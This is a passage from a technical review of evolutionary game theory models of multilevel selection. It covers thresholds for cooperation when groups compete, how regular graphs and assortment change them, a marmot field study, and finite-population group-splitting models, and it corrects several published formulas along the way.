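The graph raises the threshold if c is above 1/4, lowers it if c is between 1/12 and 1/4, and sustains some cooperation in single groups if c is below 1/12. (Cooney places c = 0.1 in this last region, but at that cost rare cooperators still do slightly worse than defectors on the graph.)

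In the last row, the groups behave as in a hawk-dove game, so among-group selection adds to the cooperation that each group already maintains only when λ exceeds 4.42. This threshold is higher than the well-mixed one of 4.08, even though Cooney describes the graph as helping at both levels in this region. As in the hawk-dove game with very harmful fights, it is higher because nearly all-cooperator groups have less of an advantage over settled groups than over all-defector groups. The population is still better off with the graph at every λ. At λ = 6, its average payoff is 0.20 per member, compared with 0.16 in well-mixed groups.

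Cooney shows that in games where well-mixed groups do best with some defectors, death-birth updating on a graph can sustain a mix of cooperators and defectors in a single group, but never full cooperation. Strong enough assortment or reciprocity can sustain full cooperation in the same games.

Imitation with k = 3 never lowers the threshold for these games. Lowering it requires b + 2d > 3c, but a well-mixed group does best with some defectors only if b + 2d < c. With k = 4, imitation lowers the threshold for a few games with very low costs.

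Cooney also compares graphs by how many of these games let a single group keep some cooperators. The measure is an area on a chart whose axes are the best share of cooperators for a well-mixed group and the ratio of c to the size of d. Under death-birth updating, the area is (k − 1)/(4k²), which is largest at k = 3. For imitation, Cooney reports that k = 6 is best, but the calculation has k + 3 where it should have k − 3. The corrected area is (k − 3)²/[4k²(k + 1)], which is zero at k = 3 and largest at k = 10. So even without competition among groups, the sparsest graph is not always the most favourable.

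The same chart gives a different ranking when groups compete. Under death-birth updating, the area in which the graph lowers the threshold or sustains some cooperation by itself is (k − 1)²/(8k). This area grows with k and is about six times as large at k = 10 as at k = 3. These areas depend on the choice of axes and don't measure how common the games are in nature. They also don't reflect the size of the reductions in λ*, most of which are tiny for large k.

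## Assumptions behind the graph result, and evidence about them

The published thresholds for graphs use an equation that Ohtsuki and Nowak derived for a single population, where it matters whether cooperators decline but not how fast. When groups compete, the speed of the decline helps determine whether cooperation survives, so a simplification that was harmless in a single population may matter here.

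### The clock behind λ

Before its last simplification, Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation reads

dx/dt = wF_k x(1 − x)(d·x − c + Δ_k),

where w is the strength of selection and F_k is a rate factor that depends on the number of neighbours and the update rule. They then drop wF_k. Their payoffs are sums over all k neighbours, while the group payoff in Cooney's model is an average per interaction. Dividing their factors by k puts both levels on the same footing. (Summing payoffs at both levels would give the same thresholds, because k would cancel.)

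| Update rule | Rate factor F_k | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | (k + 1)(k − 2)²/[k²(k − 1)] | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Imitation | (k + 3)(k − 2)²/[(k + 1)²(k − 1)] | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Birth-death | (k − 2)²/[k(k − 1)] | 0.17 | 0.71 |

All three factors approach 1 as k grows, which is the value for a well-mixed group. McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*, derived the equation again and obtained the same factors for death-birth and imitation updating. (They print the death-birth and birth-death payoff shifts under each other's headings, but the expansions above them are correct.)

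The constant for birth-death updating is left open, but we can check it by counting births in the donation game. A defector earns c more per interaction than a neighbouring cooperator, as in a well-mixed group. But a cooperator's neighbour is a defector with probability (1 − x)(k − 2)/(k − 1) instead of 1 − x, and the probability that a defector's neighbour is a cooperator is reduced by the same factor. Selection against cooperators therefore runs at (k − 2)/(k − 1) times its well-mixed speed. Multiplying F_k by the published rate of kc/(k − 2) gives exactly this speed.

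The relative selection strength was defined as λ = Λw_G/w_I, where Λ is the frequency of group events relative to individual ones. If F_k is dropped inside groups and λ is held fixed, competition among groups slows down by the same factor. On a death-birth graph with k = 3, groups then compete at only 22% of the pace they would have if well-mixed. To compare populations that differ only in their graphs, we have to multiply the published thresholds by F_k. For the donation game this gives

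death-birth: λ* = θ[(k − 2)/(k − 1)](c − b/k)/(b − c),

birth-death: λ* = θ[(k − 2)/(k − 1)]c/(b − c).

The first formula holds as long as defectors win inside groups, that is, when b/c is below k. The thresholds below, for b = 1.5, c = 1 and θ = 2, are calculated from published formulas rather than taken from a published result.

| Neighbours, k | Death-birth | Imitation | Birth-death |
|---|---|---|---|
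| 3 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.92 | 2.67 |
| 7 | 2.62 | 2.73 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 3.02 | 3.09 | 3.56 |
| 24 | 3.59 | 3.60 | 3.83 |
| Well-mixed | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

At k = 3, the published thresholds were 4.5, 7 and 12, all above the well-mixed value. With the factor restored, every graph in the table lowers the threshold below that value. At λ = 3, well-mixed groups lose all their cooperators, while the average share of cooperators is 67% on a death-birth graph with k = 3 and 33% on a birth-death graph.

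Clustering slows the spread of defectors. When defectors are rare and k = 3, half of a defector's neighbours are also defectors, so half of its offspring replace other defectors and leave the group's composition unchanged. If one unit of time is 1/w births per individual, a well-mixed group takes 6.9 units to fall from 99.9% cooperators to 50%, or about 690 births per individual when w = 0.01. With k = 3, the same fall takes 13.8 units under birth-death updating and 27.6 under death-birth updating, which also reduces the defector's advantage. The slower decline gives groups more time to compete before they lose their cooperators.

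Two of the more surprising published results no longer hold after the change of clock. In a donation game, the restored thresholds are below the well-mixed value for every k and rise steadily with k under all three rules, so the sparsest graph always has the lowest threshold and the intermediate optimum disappears. The optimum also disappears under death-birth updating in Cooney's example with b = 2.5, c = 1 and d = −1, where the threshold at k = 3 falls from 9.5 to 2.1, compared with 8 in well-mixed groups. The change does not affect the one-group rules, because multiplying a rate by a positive number cannot change its sign.

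In other games, graphs can still raise the threshold. Under birth-death updating, the restored threshold is higher than the well-mixed one if d exceeds kc/[2(k − 1)], which is 0.75 when k = 3 and c = 1. A cooperator that competes with a neighbouring defector misses the extra payoff d in that encounter, and when d is large this loss outweighs the benefit of the slower pace. With b = 1.5, c = 1, d = 0.9 and θ = 2, a graph with k = 3 and birth-death updating raises the threshold from 0.14 to 0.29.

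Using a clock that drops F_k separates a graph's effect on the game from its effect on the speed. It would also suit a population whose groups reproduce more slowly when their composition changes more slowly. But F_k is an odd measure of how fast composition changes. Part of it, (k − 2)/(k − 1), reflects how often births replace one type with the other. The rest comes from writing the equation so that the original payoffs keep a coefficient of 1.

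We could instead let groups compete each time a fixed number of births have changed a group's composition, counting births as they would occur without selection. The thresholds at k = 3 would then be 2 under death-birth updating, 3.5 under imitation and 4 under birth-death updating. Even with this timing, no graph raises the threshold in a donation game.

Measuring time in births per individual seems the better default. This keeps Λ, w_G and w_I fixed, as the definition of λ requires, and changes only who lives next to whom. The published thresholds are correct for λ on their own scale, but that scale changes with k and the update rule, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether a graph helps.

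### Slow selection and frequent copying

The equation also assumes that selection inside groups is weak. Cooney warns that competition among groups may have to be weak as well, so that the two levels operate on comparable time scales. A finite λ only partly guarantees this, because it keeps the product Λw_G small when w_I is small, but Λ itself can still be large if payoffs have little effect on group events.

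Suppose w_I = 0.01 and λ = 4, so Λw_G = 0.04. If w_G = 1, then Λ = 0.04, and each group is copied at a baseline rate of once for every 25 births per individual. If w_G = 0.01, then Λ = 4, and the baseline rate is four copies per group for every birth per individual. These two populations behave alike in a well-mixed model but may behave differently on a graph, where the difference depends on whether a copied group keeps its spatial arrangement.

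In Cooney and colleagues' model, one group copies the strategic composition of another, and the equation tracks only the share of cooperators. When a cluster of cells splits, many neighbours might stay together. But a village that adopts another village's mix of behaviours would be unlikely to copy its friendships too. Cooperators and defectors might then be scattered at random in the new copy, and clusters would have to form again.

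How long this takes follows from Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation for neighbourhoods. Let r be the amount by which a cooperator's chance of having a cooperating neighbour exceeds a defector's. Under death-birth and birth-death updating without selection, time in births per individual gives

dr/dt = (2/k)(1 − r)[1 − (k − 1)r].

Clustering starts at r = 0 and grows towards 1/(k − 1). With k = 3, it reaches 90% of this limit after about 2.6 births per individual. If groups are copied once every 25 births per individual, they spend nearly all their time near the limit, so scattering the members of each copy makes little difference. If groups are copied four times for every birth per individual, clusters have little time to form.

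In the extreme case, constant scattering keeps r at zero. With b = 1.5, c = 1, θ = 2 and k = 3, the death-birth threshold then rises from 1 to 2.67, and the birth-death threshold rises from 2 to 6, which is higher than in well-mixed groups. Without clustering, a defector next to a cooperator has a payoff c + b/k higher, because it gets that cooperator's help and gives none back, and the cooperator has no extra cooperating neighbours to make up the difference. So the finding that birth-death graphs help in donation games, even on the restored clock, holds only if group copying is rare or keeps neighbours together.

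### Loops, rare defectors and unequal neighbours

Pair approximation needs a graph with few short loops, and a random graph has few only if k is small compared with the size of the group. A random 3-regular graph contains only about 1.3 triangles on average, regardless of group size. With k = 10 the average is about 120, which is a lot for a group of 500, so the approximation needs much larger groups at that k. In a group of eight with k = 3, short loops are unavoidable.

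McAvoy and Hauert tested the approximation in single populations of 500 individuals on random graphs with k = 3. They averaged at least 100,000 observed changes for every possible number of cooperators. At a selection strength of 0.01, the simulations agreed with the theory apart from small systematic deviations, but at 0.1 they departed from it. Even a strength of 0.1 can have a large effect on fitness, because it multiplies the total payoff from all neighbours. In their snowdrift game with b = 5, a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 15, which raises its fitness by 16% at strength 0.01 and by a factor of 4.5 at strength 0.1.

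Wang and colleagues report that their weak-selection results for games with punishment agree only qualitatively with earlier simulations at stronger selection. The direction of a graph's effect may therefore hold under a wider range of conditions than the threshold values do.

The small deviations at weak selection are a bigger problem for λ* than their size suggests. McAvoy and Hauert simulated imitation updating in a donation game with an average b/c of 7. This is above k + 2 = 5, so the theory predicts that cooperators increase at every mixed composition. In the simulation, cooperators decreased when nearly everyone cooperated and when nearly everyone defected. McAvoy and Hauert prove that a single defector among cooperators is expected to gain ground at any positive selection strength, because it earns more than everyone else.

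The theory does not capture this because it assumes that even the rarest defectors have their usual share of defecting neighbours. In an infinite group, a tiny fraction of defectors is still a very large number of individuals, and they have had time to form clusters, but a lone defector in a group of 500 has no defectors around it. The formula for λ* uses the rate of change when defectors are rare, so finite groups may lose cooperators where the infinite-group theory predicts that cooperators persist.

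Group size also matters because the deterministic equation requires weak selection (small w) but a large N × w. If N × w is too small, chance will outweigh selection. With 500 members and w = 0.01, N × w is only 5.

Differences between individuals are easier to accommodate, at least when they depend on position in the graph. McAvoy and Hauert show that, in this case, a donation game under weak selection has the same dynamics as one in which everyone has the average benefit and the average cost. If offspring instead inherit their parent's benefit and cost, cooperators with low costs can increase for a while even under birth-death updating, although defectors still eventually take over.

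The graph result is harder to extend to networks where individuals have unequal numbers of neighbours. Ohtsuki and Nowak report that the one-group rules b/c > k and b/c > k + 2, with k as the average number of neighbours, also held in simulations on random networks and on scale-free networks, where a few individuals have very many links. They conjecture that their equation extends to many such graphs but could not prove it. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* takes a step towards this by treating networks in which everyone in the same community has the same number of neighbours. These results concern the direction or course of selection in one population. The threshold for competing groups also depends on how fast rare defectors spread, which the average k may not predict when some defectors have many neighbours and others have few.

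The equation also assumes that offspring spread along the same links through which individuals help each other. But an animal may groom its neighbours while its young settle elsewhere. McAvoy and Hauert cite earlier work showing that cooperation can be harder to sustain when the graph of helping differs from the graph of offspring dispersal.

### The missing simulation

The most direct test would be to simulate many groups, each with its own k-regular graph, and let the groups copy one another. No such simulation seems to have been published. The two closest studies use different structures. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) simulates 1,000 groups arranged on a circle, but its graph connects the groups rather than the individuals inside them. *When groups attract* (2026) lets individuals imitate other individuals or successful groups on hypergraphs,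 which are networks whose links join more than two members. Each individual belongs to several groups at once, so no group can replace another as a whole.

A simulation could settle several of the questions above with little computation. Under the restored thresholds, with b = 1.5, c = 1, θ = 2 and λ = 3, groups on a death-birth graph with k = 3 should keep their cooperators and well-mixed groups should lose them. Running the same population twice, once with group copies that keep the arrangement of members and once with copies that scatter it, would show how much the arrangement matters. The groups would need to be large, because chance births in small groups can produce all-cooperator groups, which the theory leaves out.

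### A field study of marmots

Evidence from nature is further removed from the models. In *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild*, Philson, Martin and Blumstein (2025) asked whether an animal's fitness depends on its own social position, its group's social structure, or both. They used 19 years of data from a Colorado site on yellow-bellied marmots, which are ground-dwelling squirrels that hibernate. They built social networks for 180 groups (172 in the paper's introduction) from 42,369 friendly interactions, such as grooming, greeting and play. The groups had 2 to 35 members and averaged about eight.

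The study paired four measures of an individual's position with four measures of its group's network, such as the number of an animal's social partners with the proportion of possible relationships that existed in its group. A contextual analysis then related both kinds of measure to survival and reproduction in the same regression. The individual coefficients show how fitness changes with an animal's position relative to its own group, and the group coefficients show how it changes with the group's structure.

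Adult females reproduced more successfully if they had fewer direct partners but were socially closer to the group as a whole. They survived hibernation better in groups that were harder to split and had fewer closed triangles of relationships. Yearling males also survived hibernation better in groups that were harder to split, while adult males survived it better in groups whose members were less close. No individual or group measure predicted survival over the summer, when predators cause 98% of deaths.

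The average selection gradient was 0.76 (standard error 0.26) for individual measures and 1.03 (standard error 0.43) for group measures. Philson and colleagues conclude that selection on group structure is at least as strong as selection on individual behaviour. The standard errors are too large to conclude that it is stronger, and some of the group effects lost statistical significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. The results are still evidence against the common assumption that group-level effects must be negligible. They are correlational, and Philson and colleagues call for experiments to establish causes.

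Both gradients, 1.03 and 0.76, describe the fitness of individuals, while among-group selection in the models means that whole groups replace other groups. Their ratio, about 1.4, is therefore not an estimate of λ. The study did not measure how often groups replace each other, and its authors say that their approach does not assign fitness to groups. They also scaled individual traits within each group and group traits across all groups, so the ratio depends on how much each kind of trait varies. Finally, the traits describe sociability, and having many grooming partners is not the same as giving up fitness to benefit them.

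Philson and colleagues also use their data to answer the old objection that groups turn over too slowly for selection among them to matter. Marmot groups restructure every year, while animals that reach adulthood live about four years on average, so individual marmots outlast their groups. This removes one premise of the objection, but fast turnover is not the same as a high Λ. In the models, a successful group leaves a copy with the same share of cooperators. Marmot groups instead change through births, deaths and dispersal, with most males and about half the females leaving as yearlings. This reshuffling can erase the differences among groups that among-group selection depends on.

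## What strong among-group selection can and cannot achieve

When among-group selection is stronger than the threshold λ*, a population keeps some of its cooperators, but its members may still earn less than they could. In some games, they do not reach the best outcome however strong among-group selection is.

### The long-run average payoff

Take the groups in which at most a tiny fraction y of members defect. Within-group selection thins out this set at the rate θ[π_D(1) − π_C(1)], as in the derivation of λ*. Among-group selection adds to it at the rate λ[G(1) − Ḡ], because these groups earn about G(1) and the population as a whole averages Ḡ. In a steady population the two rates are equal, so

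Ḡ = G(1) − (θ/λ)[π_D(1) − π_C(1)].

Cooney and colleagues also write this as a weighted average of the payoffs of all-defector and all-cooperator groups,

Ḡ = (λ*/λ)G(0) + (1 − λ*/λ)G(1).

(Their preprint mistakenly inverts the first weight, writing it as λ/λ*.) The average payoff therefore starts from G(0) at the threshold and approaches G(1) as λ grows. In the donation game with b = 1.5, c = 1 and θ = 2, it is 0.5 − 2/λ, so doubling λ halves its distance from 0.5. The average payoff is 0.25 at λ = 8, 0.4 at λ = 20 and 0.48 at λ = 100.

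If the starting distribution has two tail exponents instead of one, the population never settles, but Cooney and Mori still bound its time-averaged payoff. With exponents of 1 and 3 and λ = 10, this average ends up between 0.2 and 0.4 in the same game.

A lone defector among cooperators always has an advantage in a prisoner's dilemma, so the term subtracted from G(1) is positive and the long-run average never exceeds G(1). This limit doesn't matter in a donation game, where no group earns more than an all-cooperator group, but it does matter in games where some mixed groups earn more.

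### Why the average cannot stay above G(1)

Cooney and colleagues prove that such mixed groups cannot take over, however large λ is. Their proof doesn't assume that the population reaches a steady state.

As cooperation declines in a group and its copies from a starting point near full cooperation, their number grows by the factor e^(λ × accumulated payoff), leaving aside competition with the rest of the population. Over a time t, the accumulated payoff is G(1)t plus whatever the groups earned above or below G(1). The proof depends on the amount earned above G(1) having a fixed upper limit, however long t is. A group can stay near full cooperation for a very long time, but its payoff there is almost exactly G(1), and the difference shrinks in proportion to its fraction of defectors. It then passes through the mixed compositions that earn more than G(1) in a limited time, and as defectors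 keep spreading, it reaches compositions that earn less than G(1).

The number of copies therefore never exceeds Ce^(λG(1)t), where C depends on λ but not on t. Competition divides this number by a factor that grows at a rate of λ times the population's average payoff. If that average stayed above G(1), the shares of all the groups would eventually add up to less than 1, which is impossible.

The limit applies to long-run averages. A population in which every group starts with the most profitable mix of cooperators and defectors can earn more than G(1) for a while. But the population later loses all its cooperators because no group starts near full cooperation.

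### Half cooperators instead of three-quarters

In the earlier example with b = 2.5, c = 1 and d = −1, the group payoff is G(x) = 1.5x − x². The average payoff per member peaks at 0.5625 when 75% of the group cooperates, and falls to 0.5 when either everyone or only half the group cooperates.

When θ = 2 and λ is above the threshold of 8, the long-run average payoff is 0.5 − 4/λ. The steady distribution for this game has an exact formula, which gives the most common composition in the last column.

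| λ | Average payoff | Share of cooperators in the most common groups |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 0.30 | 20% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.46 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0.496 | 49% |
| Without limit | 0.50 | 50% |

As λ grows, the whole population concentrates at 50% cooperators, and groups with the best mix, 75% cooperators, become very rare. At λ = 100, the density of groups at 50% is more than 200 times the density at 75%.

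The population ends up at 50% cooperation because cooperation in all its groups is falling from near 100%, and the number of these groups grows as long as they earn more than the population average, which is close to 0.5 when λ is large. They still earn more than that at 75%, so their number doesn't peak until 50%, where their payoff drops to the average, and it falls after that. In this game, between 100% and 50%, the groups' number grows only as much as it would in 1.4 units of time at the best composition.

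Cooney describes individual selection as casting a long shadow on multilevel selection, an effect the literature calls the shadow of lower-level selection. The effect remains even when within-group selection is negligible relative to among-group selection. If there were no within-group selection, groups would keep their composition forever, and those with 75% cooperators would take over. With any within-group selection, no mixed group keeps its composition, and even a slow decline matters in the long run.

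The shadow takes time to appear. Suppose λ is very large and the starting distribution includes groups of every composition. Groups with 75% cooperators fill the population almost at once. As these groups lose cooperators, groups that began with more cooperators overtake them. Cooney and colleagues' solution for the distribution at any time implies that the leading groups are always those whose current payoff equals their payoff at the start. After 0.63 units of time, the leading groups have 65% cooperators, down from 85% at the start. After 1.5 units, they have 55%, down from 95%. The average payoff falls from 0.5625 towards 0.5.

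### How large the loss can be

For the games considered here, G(x) is a parabola, so the two compositions with average payoff G(1) are equally far from its peak. One is x = 1, where everyone cooperates. If groups do best with a share x* of cooperators, the other is 2x* − 1, and the population concentrates there as λ grows. This share can be far below x*. With b = 2.1, c = 1 and d = −1, groups do best with 55% cooperators, which gives an average payoff of 0.30, but even unlimited among-group selection leaves only 10% cooperators and an average payoff of 0.1.

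A modest change in the game can also remove the loss. Cooney and Mori compare b = 2.5 with b = 3, keeping c and d the same. With b = 3, full cooperation is best, and the population comes as close to it as we like if λ is large enough.

The limit is on payoff and does not always mean too little cooperation. If some groups start with no defectors, the population converges to full cooperation, even in games where a mix of cooperators and defectors would give a higher payoff. In the game with b = 2.5, its payoff at full cooperation is 0.5, the same as that of the population with half cooperators.

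The second case needs a more complicated payoff curve. An example is a task in which a few defectors badly disrupt a group of cooperators, while a more even mix does better than full cooperation. As defectors spread, the group passes through the bad compositions before it reaches the good ones. Cooney and Mori prove that if the group loses more in the first stretch than it ever regains in the second, the population concentrates at full cooperation as λ grows, at least when θ is greater than 1. The population then has more cooperators than is best for it.

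### Graphs remove the gap by lowering the peak

In games like these, clustering on a k-regular graph raises the share of cooperators at which groups do best. Cooney finds that this share becomes

x*_k = min{[(k − 1)x* − 1/2]/(k − 2), 1},

where x* is the best composition for a well-mixed group. In the game with b = 2.5, c = 1 and d = −1, this gives full cooperation for k = 3. More generally, k = 3 makes full cooperation best whenever x* is at least 75%, and a higher x* allows more neighbours. If x* is 90%, for example, full cooperation is best for every k up to 6.

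Cooney suggests that a sparse graph can erase the shadow of lower-level selection, so that the population's most common composition matches the best one when λ is very large.

| Neighbours, k | Best share of cooperators | Payoff at that share | Share as λ grows without limit | Payoff there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.500 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 0.510 | 75% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 78% | 0.543 | 56% | 0.5 |
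| Well-mixed | 75% | 0.5625 | 50% | 0.5 |

The last column is the same in every row. At k = 3, the population has twice as many cooperators as in well-mixed groups, but its payoff is no higher. The gap between that payoff and the best attainable one closes because the best attainable payoff falls from 0.5625 to 0.5.

The fall follows from the group payoff on a graph, G_k(x), which can also be written as

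G_k(x) = G(x) + d·x(1 − x)/(k − 1).

When d is negative, the last term lowers the payoff of every mixed group and leaves single-type groups unchanged. Full cooperation becomes the best composition at k = 3 only because the term lowers the payoffs of the mixed groups that used to do better.

A graph can still raise the average payoff at a finite λ by lowering λ*. At λ = 20, well-mixed groups average 0.30 in this game. Under death-birth updating with k = 3, the average is 0.26 with the published threshold of 9.5, and 0.45 with the threshold of 2.1 obtained by measuring time in births per individual. If that is the right way to measure time, the graph brings the average payoff much closer to 0.5 at the same λ, but it cannot raise it above 0.5.

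### Does assortment raise the best payoff?

Assortment with probability r has the same effect on the group payoff:

G_r(x) = G(x) + r·d·x(1 − x),

which is the formula for a graph with r in place of 1/(k − 1). When d is negative, G_r(x) falls at every mixed composition as r rises, so its highest value cannot rise.

Cooney's 2020 preprint nevertheless states that the best group payoff rises with r. The cause is an algebraic slip. While a mix is still best, the highest value of G_r(x) is

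(b − c + rd)²/[−4d(1 − r)],

but the preprint has 4d²(1 − r)² in the denominator. In the example, the correct formula gives 0.5625 at r = 0, 0.528 at r = 0.2 and 0.5 at r = 0.5. The printed one gives 1 at r = 0.5. That cannot be right, because full cooperation is the best composition at this r, and an all-cooperator group earns 0.5 whatever r is.

The same preprint is correct that the best payoff falls for indirect reciprocity. In the example, it is 0.5 when cooperators recognise a third of the defectors they meet.

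The slip does not affect the thresholds or the long-run average payoff, which does rise with r. At λ = 20, the average payoff rises from 0.30 without assortment to 0.35 with r = 0.2 and 0.425 with r = 0.5. Assortment thus makes the population better off even though it lowers the payoff of the best possible group. This is possible because the population would not stay at the best mix anyway, and assortment slows the loss of its most cooperative groups.

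### How hard should cooperators work?

So far, cooperation has been all or nothing. Cooney and colleagues also study a game in which individuals differ in how much effort they make. An individual with effort e whose partner makes effort ẽ receives

(a − e)ẽ,

where a is a positive constant. More effort by the partner always helps, and more effort of one's own always hurts if the partner makes any effort. If everyone makes the same effort e, each earns e(a − e), which is highest at e = a/2. This is the social optimum. In a single population where effort can mutate and pass to offspring, selection drives it down towards zero.

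Now let each group contain cooperators with effort e_C and defectors with a lower effort e_D. Substituting the payoffs into the general formula gives

λ* = θe_C/(a − e_C − e_D).

Harder-working cooperators need stronger among-group selection, because a defector gains more by not matching their effort. But they also raise the payoff of an all-cooperator group, as long as e_C is below a/2. The long-run average payoff reflects both effects:

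Ḡ = e_C(a − e_C) − (θ/λ)e_C(e_C − e_D).

For given λ, θ and e_D, it is highest when

e_C = (λa + θe_D)/[2(λ + θ)].

This is below a/2 at every finite λ and approaches a/2 as λ grows. Cooney and colleagues call this a second-best solution, an economists' term for the best achievable outcome when a constraint rules out the true optimum. Here the constraint is the individual advantage of defecting.

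If a = 10, θ = 2 and defectors make no effort, the social optimum is an effort of 5, which would earn everyone 25.

| λ | Best effort for cooperators | Long-run payoff at that effort | Long-run payoff at effort 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 20 | 18.75 |
| 18 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 22.2 |

When among-group selection is weak, cooperators' effort determines whether they survive. At λ = 2, cooperators who aim for the social optimum disappear, while those who make half that effort survive and the population earns half the maximum payoff. At λ = 18, the choice between these two efforts hardly matters.

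Making cooperators work harder than the social optimum can also reduce the population's overall effort. A group's average payoff depends only on its members' average effort, and it peaks at 25 when that effort is 5. If cooperators' effort, e_C, is 7, a group reaches this peak with about 71% cooperators, while an all-cooperator group earns only 21. As λ grows, the shadow of lower-level selection then leaves about 43% cooperators, with an average effort of 3 and a payoff of 21.

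With e_C = 4 and λ = 8, raising defectors' effort e_D from 0 to 1 increases the long-run payoff from 20 to 21, because defectors gain less from their lower effort. But it also raises λ* from 1.33 to 1.6, because all-defector groups become stronger competitors.

The calculation compares populations whose effort levels are fixed, so it does not by itself show that selection would produce the second-best effort. Cooney and Mori proved that when types of group that play different games compete, and individuals never move between types, the type with the highest long-run payoff takes over. At λ = 8, groups whose cooperators make an effort of 4 would therefore displace groups whose cooperators make an effort of 5, provided both types start with the same θ. This might not hold if effort could mutate within a group, because individuals with slightly lower effort would have an advantage over their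 neighbours in every group.

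## Finite populations, splitting groups and direct contests

The threshold λ* comes from a model with infinitely many groups, each infinitely large, that reproduce by making exact copies of themselves. Real groups are finite, often reproduce by splitting, and sometimes displace one another in direct conflict. Models with these features also give minimum conditions for cooperation, but the conditions differ, and some do not depend on the tail exponent θ.

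### Small groups that split

In Traulsen and Nowak's 2006 model, only individuals reproduce. The population has m groups of at most n members each, and every step goes as follows.

1. One individual in the whole population reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness. Fitness depends slightly on the individual's average payoff from a donation game with the other members of its group. The offspring joins its parent's group.
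2. If the group has now outgrown its maximum size, it usually loses a random member.
3. With a small probability q, it splits instead. Its members scatter at random over two new groups, and a random other group disappears, so the number of groups stays at m.

Here, a group's reproduction rate follows from how fast its members reproduce. Members of an all-cooperator group have more offspring than members of an all-defector group, so their group exceeds its size limit and splits more often.

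Suppose a single cooperator appears among defectors. If splitting is rare, one type takes over each group long before that group splits. If selection is also weak, a lone mutant whose fitness is higher by a small fraction s takes over a population of N individuals with probability approximately (1/N)[1 + (N − 1)s/2].

The cooperator must first take over its own group. It earns c + b/(n − 1) less than the defectors there, because it pays c and cannot receive its own help. Its group must then take over the other m − 1 groups, and at this stage all-cooperator groups have an advantage of b − c. A mutant with no effect on payoffs would succeed with probability 1/(nm). Multiplying the probabilities of the two stages shows that the cooperator does better than this if

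(m − 1)(b − c) > (n − 1)c + b, or b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2).

With many groups, this is close to Traulsen and Nowak's rule,

b/c > 1 + n/m.

For 50 groups of ten, the rule requires a benefit-to-cost ratio above 1.2, and the more exact version gives 1.21. Dividing the same 500 individuals into ten groups of fifty raises these thresholds to 6 and 7.25. Larger groups make it easier for defectors to win within a group, and having fewer groups weakens selection among them.

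When selection is weak, meeting the condition only slightly improves a cooperator's chance of taking over. With 50 groups of ten, b = 1.5, c = 1 and payoffs that change fitness by 1% per unit, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.00214, compared with 0.002 for a neutral mutant.

### Why rare splitting does no harm

The rule does not contain q, which is surprising given how much the frequency of group events matters for λ*. In the time each member reproduces once on average, a group of n members has n births, and each leads to a split with probability q, so Λ is about nq. Payoffs count equally at both levels, so λ is also about nq. With n = 10 and q = 0.001, λ is 0.01. For a flat starting distribution, the infinite-population rule b/c > 1 + θ/λ would then require a ratio above 101, while Traulsen and Nowak's rule requires one above 1.2.

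The difference comes from what happens between group events. An infinitely large mixed group stays mixed, and defectors keep gaining on cooperators. In a group of ten that starts half and half, chance and selection remove one type after about seven births per individual on average, while splits are about 100 births per individual apart. Once only one type is left, within-group selection has nothing to act on, however long it is until the next group event.

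Migration ends this safe period, because a single defector that moves into an all-cooperator group starts the contest again. Traulsen and Nowak's rule then becomes approximately

b/c > 1 + z + n/m,

where z is the average number of migrants that a group sends out during its lifetime. With one migrant per group lifetime, the required ratio for 50 groups of ten rises from 1.2 to 2.2. If migrants leave at a steady rate, rarer splitting means longer lifetimes and a larger z. So the old objection that groups reproduce too slowly does apply to this model, but only once individuals can move.

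### Which type is likelier to take over

Cooney and colleagues modify this model to look for a finite-population counterpart of λ*. Groups have a fixed size n and reproduce by copying themselves whole. Payoffs affect individual reproduction with strength w_I and group reproduction with strength w_G. Group events are again so rare that every group consists of a single type by the time it competes.

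The criterion is whether a lone cooperator among defectors is likelier to take over than a lone defector among cooperators. For the donation game, the ratio of the two probabilities is

exp[w_G(m − 1)(b − c) − w_I(n − 1)c].

Going from one cooperative group to m takes m − 1 steps, each of which favours cooperators by w_G(b − c). Going from one cooperator to n inside a group takes n − 1 steps, each of which favours defectors by w_I c. Cooney and colleagues therefore obtain a threshold for the ratio W = w_G/w_I, which they print as

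W* = [(n − 1)/(m − 2)] × c/(b − c).

The denominator should be m − 1, because their product over group-level steps has m − 1 factors. The error makes little difference when there are many groups. For 50 groups of ten with b = 1.5 and c = 1, the printed formula gives 0.375 and the corrected one gives 0.367. Corrected values for some other populations follow.

| Members per group, n | Number of groups, m | W* |
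|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 50 | 10 | 10.9 |

When payoffs count equally at both levels, W = 1 and the condition becomes b/c > 1 + (n − 1)/(m − 1), which is nearly Traulsen and Nowak's rule. The two differ because Cooney and colleagues let individuals play against themselves, so cooperators receive a little of their own help.

The infinite-population threshold for the same game is λ* = θc/(b − c), so W* has (n − 1)/(m − 1) in place of the tail exponent θ. λ* determines whether cooperation lasts in a population that starts with a given spread of groups, which θ describes. W* applies to a population that starts with one mutant, so there is no such spread.

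If mutation is very rare and equally likely in both directions, the population spends nearly all its time with only one type, and the ratio of the times spent in the two states equals the ratio of the takeover probabilities. With 50 groups of ten, b = 1.5 and c = 1, the population is all cooperators about 54% of the time when both strengths are 0.01, and about 82% when both are 0.1. W* is therefore the point above which the population spends more than half its time with all cooperators, whereas below λ* cooperators vanish altogether.

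With an extra payoff d when two cooperators meet, the corrected threshold is

W* = [(n − 1)/(2(m − 1))] × (2c − d)/(b − c + d).

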